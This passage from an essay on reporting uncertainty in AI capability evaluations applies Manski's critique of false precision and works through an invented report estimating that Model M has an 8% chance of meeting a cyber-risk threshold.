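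A regulator that requires a precaution costing 1 unit to prevent a loss of 20 is acting as if the probability of that loss were above 5%, even if everyone refuses to give a number. The advice to choose policies that suit a range of estimates works for the regulator with a 1% threshold and the cloud company with a 25% threshold, but it doesn't help the developer with a 5% threshold, whose best action changes within the range.

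In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), the economist Charles Manski criticised analysts who state exact predictions that depend on weak assumptions. One of his examples is the official forecast, given without a range, that the 2010 US health care law would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. He also criticised "wishful extrapolation", which means assuming without good reason that results from one setting will carry over to another. An evaluator who treats a simulated network as if it were a real one makes the same mistake.

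The deficit forecast was of a quantity, so it needed a prediction interval. The 8% is the probability of an event, but Manski's criticism still applies to the assumptions behind it, especially the chance that the tests missed the ability. He generally shows first what follows from weak assumptions, and then what stronger ones add. Applied to the 30 failed runs and the 20% starting probability, this approach gives the following results.

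| Assumed chance, before testing, that the tests would miss the ability | Probability of meeting the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 2% to 20% |
| 10% to 50% | 4% to 12% |
| 29% | 8% |

If safeguards cost 3 units, the break-even probability is 15%. The second row is enough to show that the developer should omit them, without anyone having to defend the exact figure of 29%. If the break-even probability is 5%, the second row still isn't enough, so the developer has to rely on the third row or pay for more tests.

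The layered table makes it harder for each side to choose the end of a range it likes. The reader experiments suggest people do this, and a defender of single numbers could cite it as an objection to ranges. With the table, a developer who prefers 4% has to claim that the tests had only a 10% chance of missing the ability, and the regulator can then ask for evidence.

### A model report for the running example

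The following invented report brings the parts together in one paragraph.

> The evaluators put the overall probability that Model M meets the cyber threshold in version 3 of the developer's policy at 8%, reading "many systems" in that threshold as at least ten. The model failed all 30 runs of their test. The probability is 2% if the tests brought out nearly all of its ability and 20% if they missed a good part of it, and the evaluators think there is a one-third chance that they did. These figures assume a 20% probability before testing; starting from 10% or 40% would give 4% or 19% overall. Two weeks' work by a second team with better tools would probably show which case is right, but 300 failed runs instead of 30 would lower the 8% only to 7%. The same doubt about the tests applies to Model N. The 8% estimate is for Model M without its safeguards, and no longer holds if users gain tools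 that the testers lacked. The developer paid for the work and commented on a draft, but the evaluators chose the figures.

The first sentence gives the number most readers need and the exact event it refers to. The version number matters because the policy may change. Stating how "many systems" is interpreted lets someone check later whether the model met the threshold, and lets a regulator score the 8% as a forecast.

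Readers can see from the two cases where the 8% comes from, and from their weights that 2% and 20% are not equally likely. A regulator whose rule uses an upper bound can take the 20%. A developer whose losses would be greater if the tests had failed can calculate them separately for each case.

The sentence about starting probabilities is for readers who doubt that the evidence supports any single number. It gives a range and explains where the range comes from.

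The next sentence covers how firm the number is and what work would change it. In the running example, the developer should pay up to 0.4 units for the second team and nothing for the extra runs. The remark about Model N is there to keep the regulator from multiplying the two models' probabilities as if they were independent.

The last two sentences help readers use the report later and judge the evaluators' independence. If someone releases better tools in three months, readers will know that the 8% no longer applies. Naming who paid lets a regulator decide whether to ask for a second opinion, though the incentive to report a low number remains. The evaluators recommend no action because the regulator, the developer and the cloud company would each need a different recommendation.
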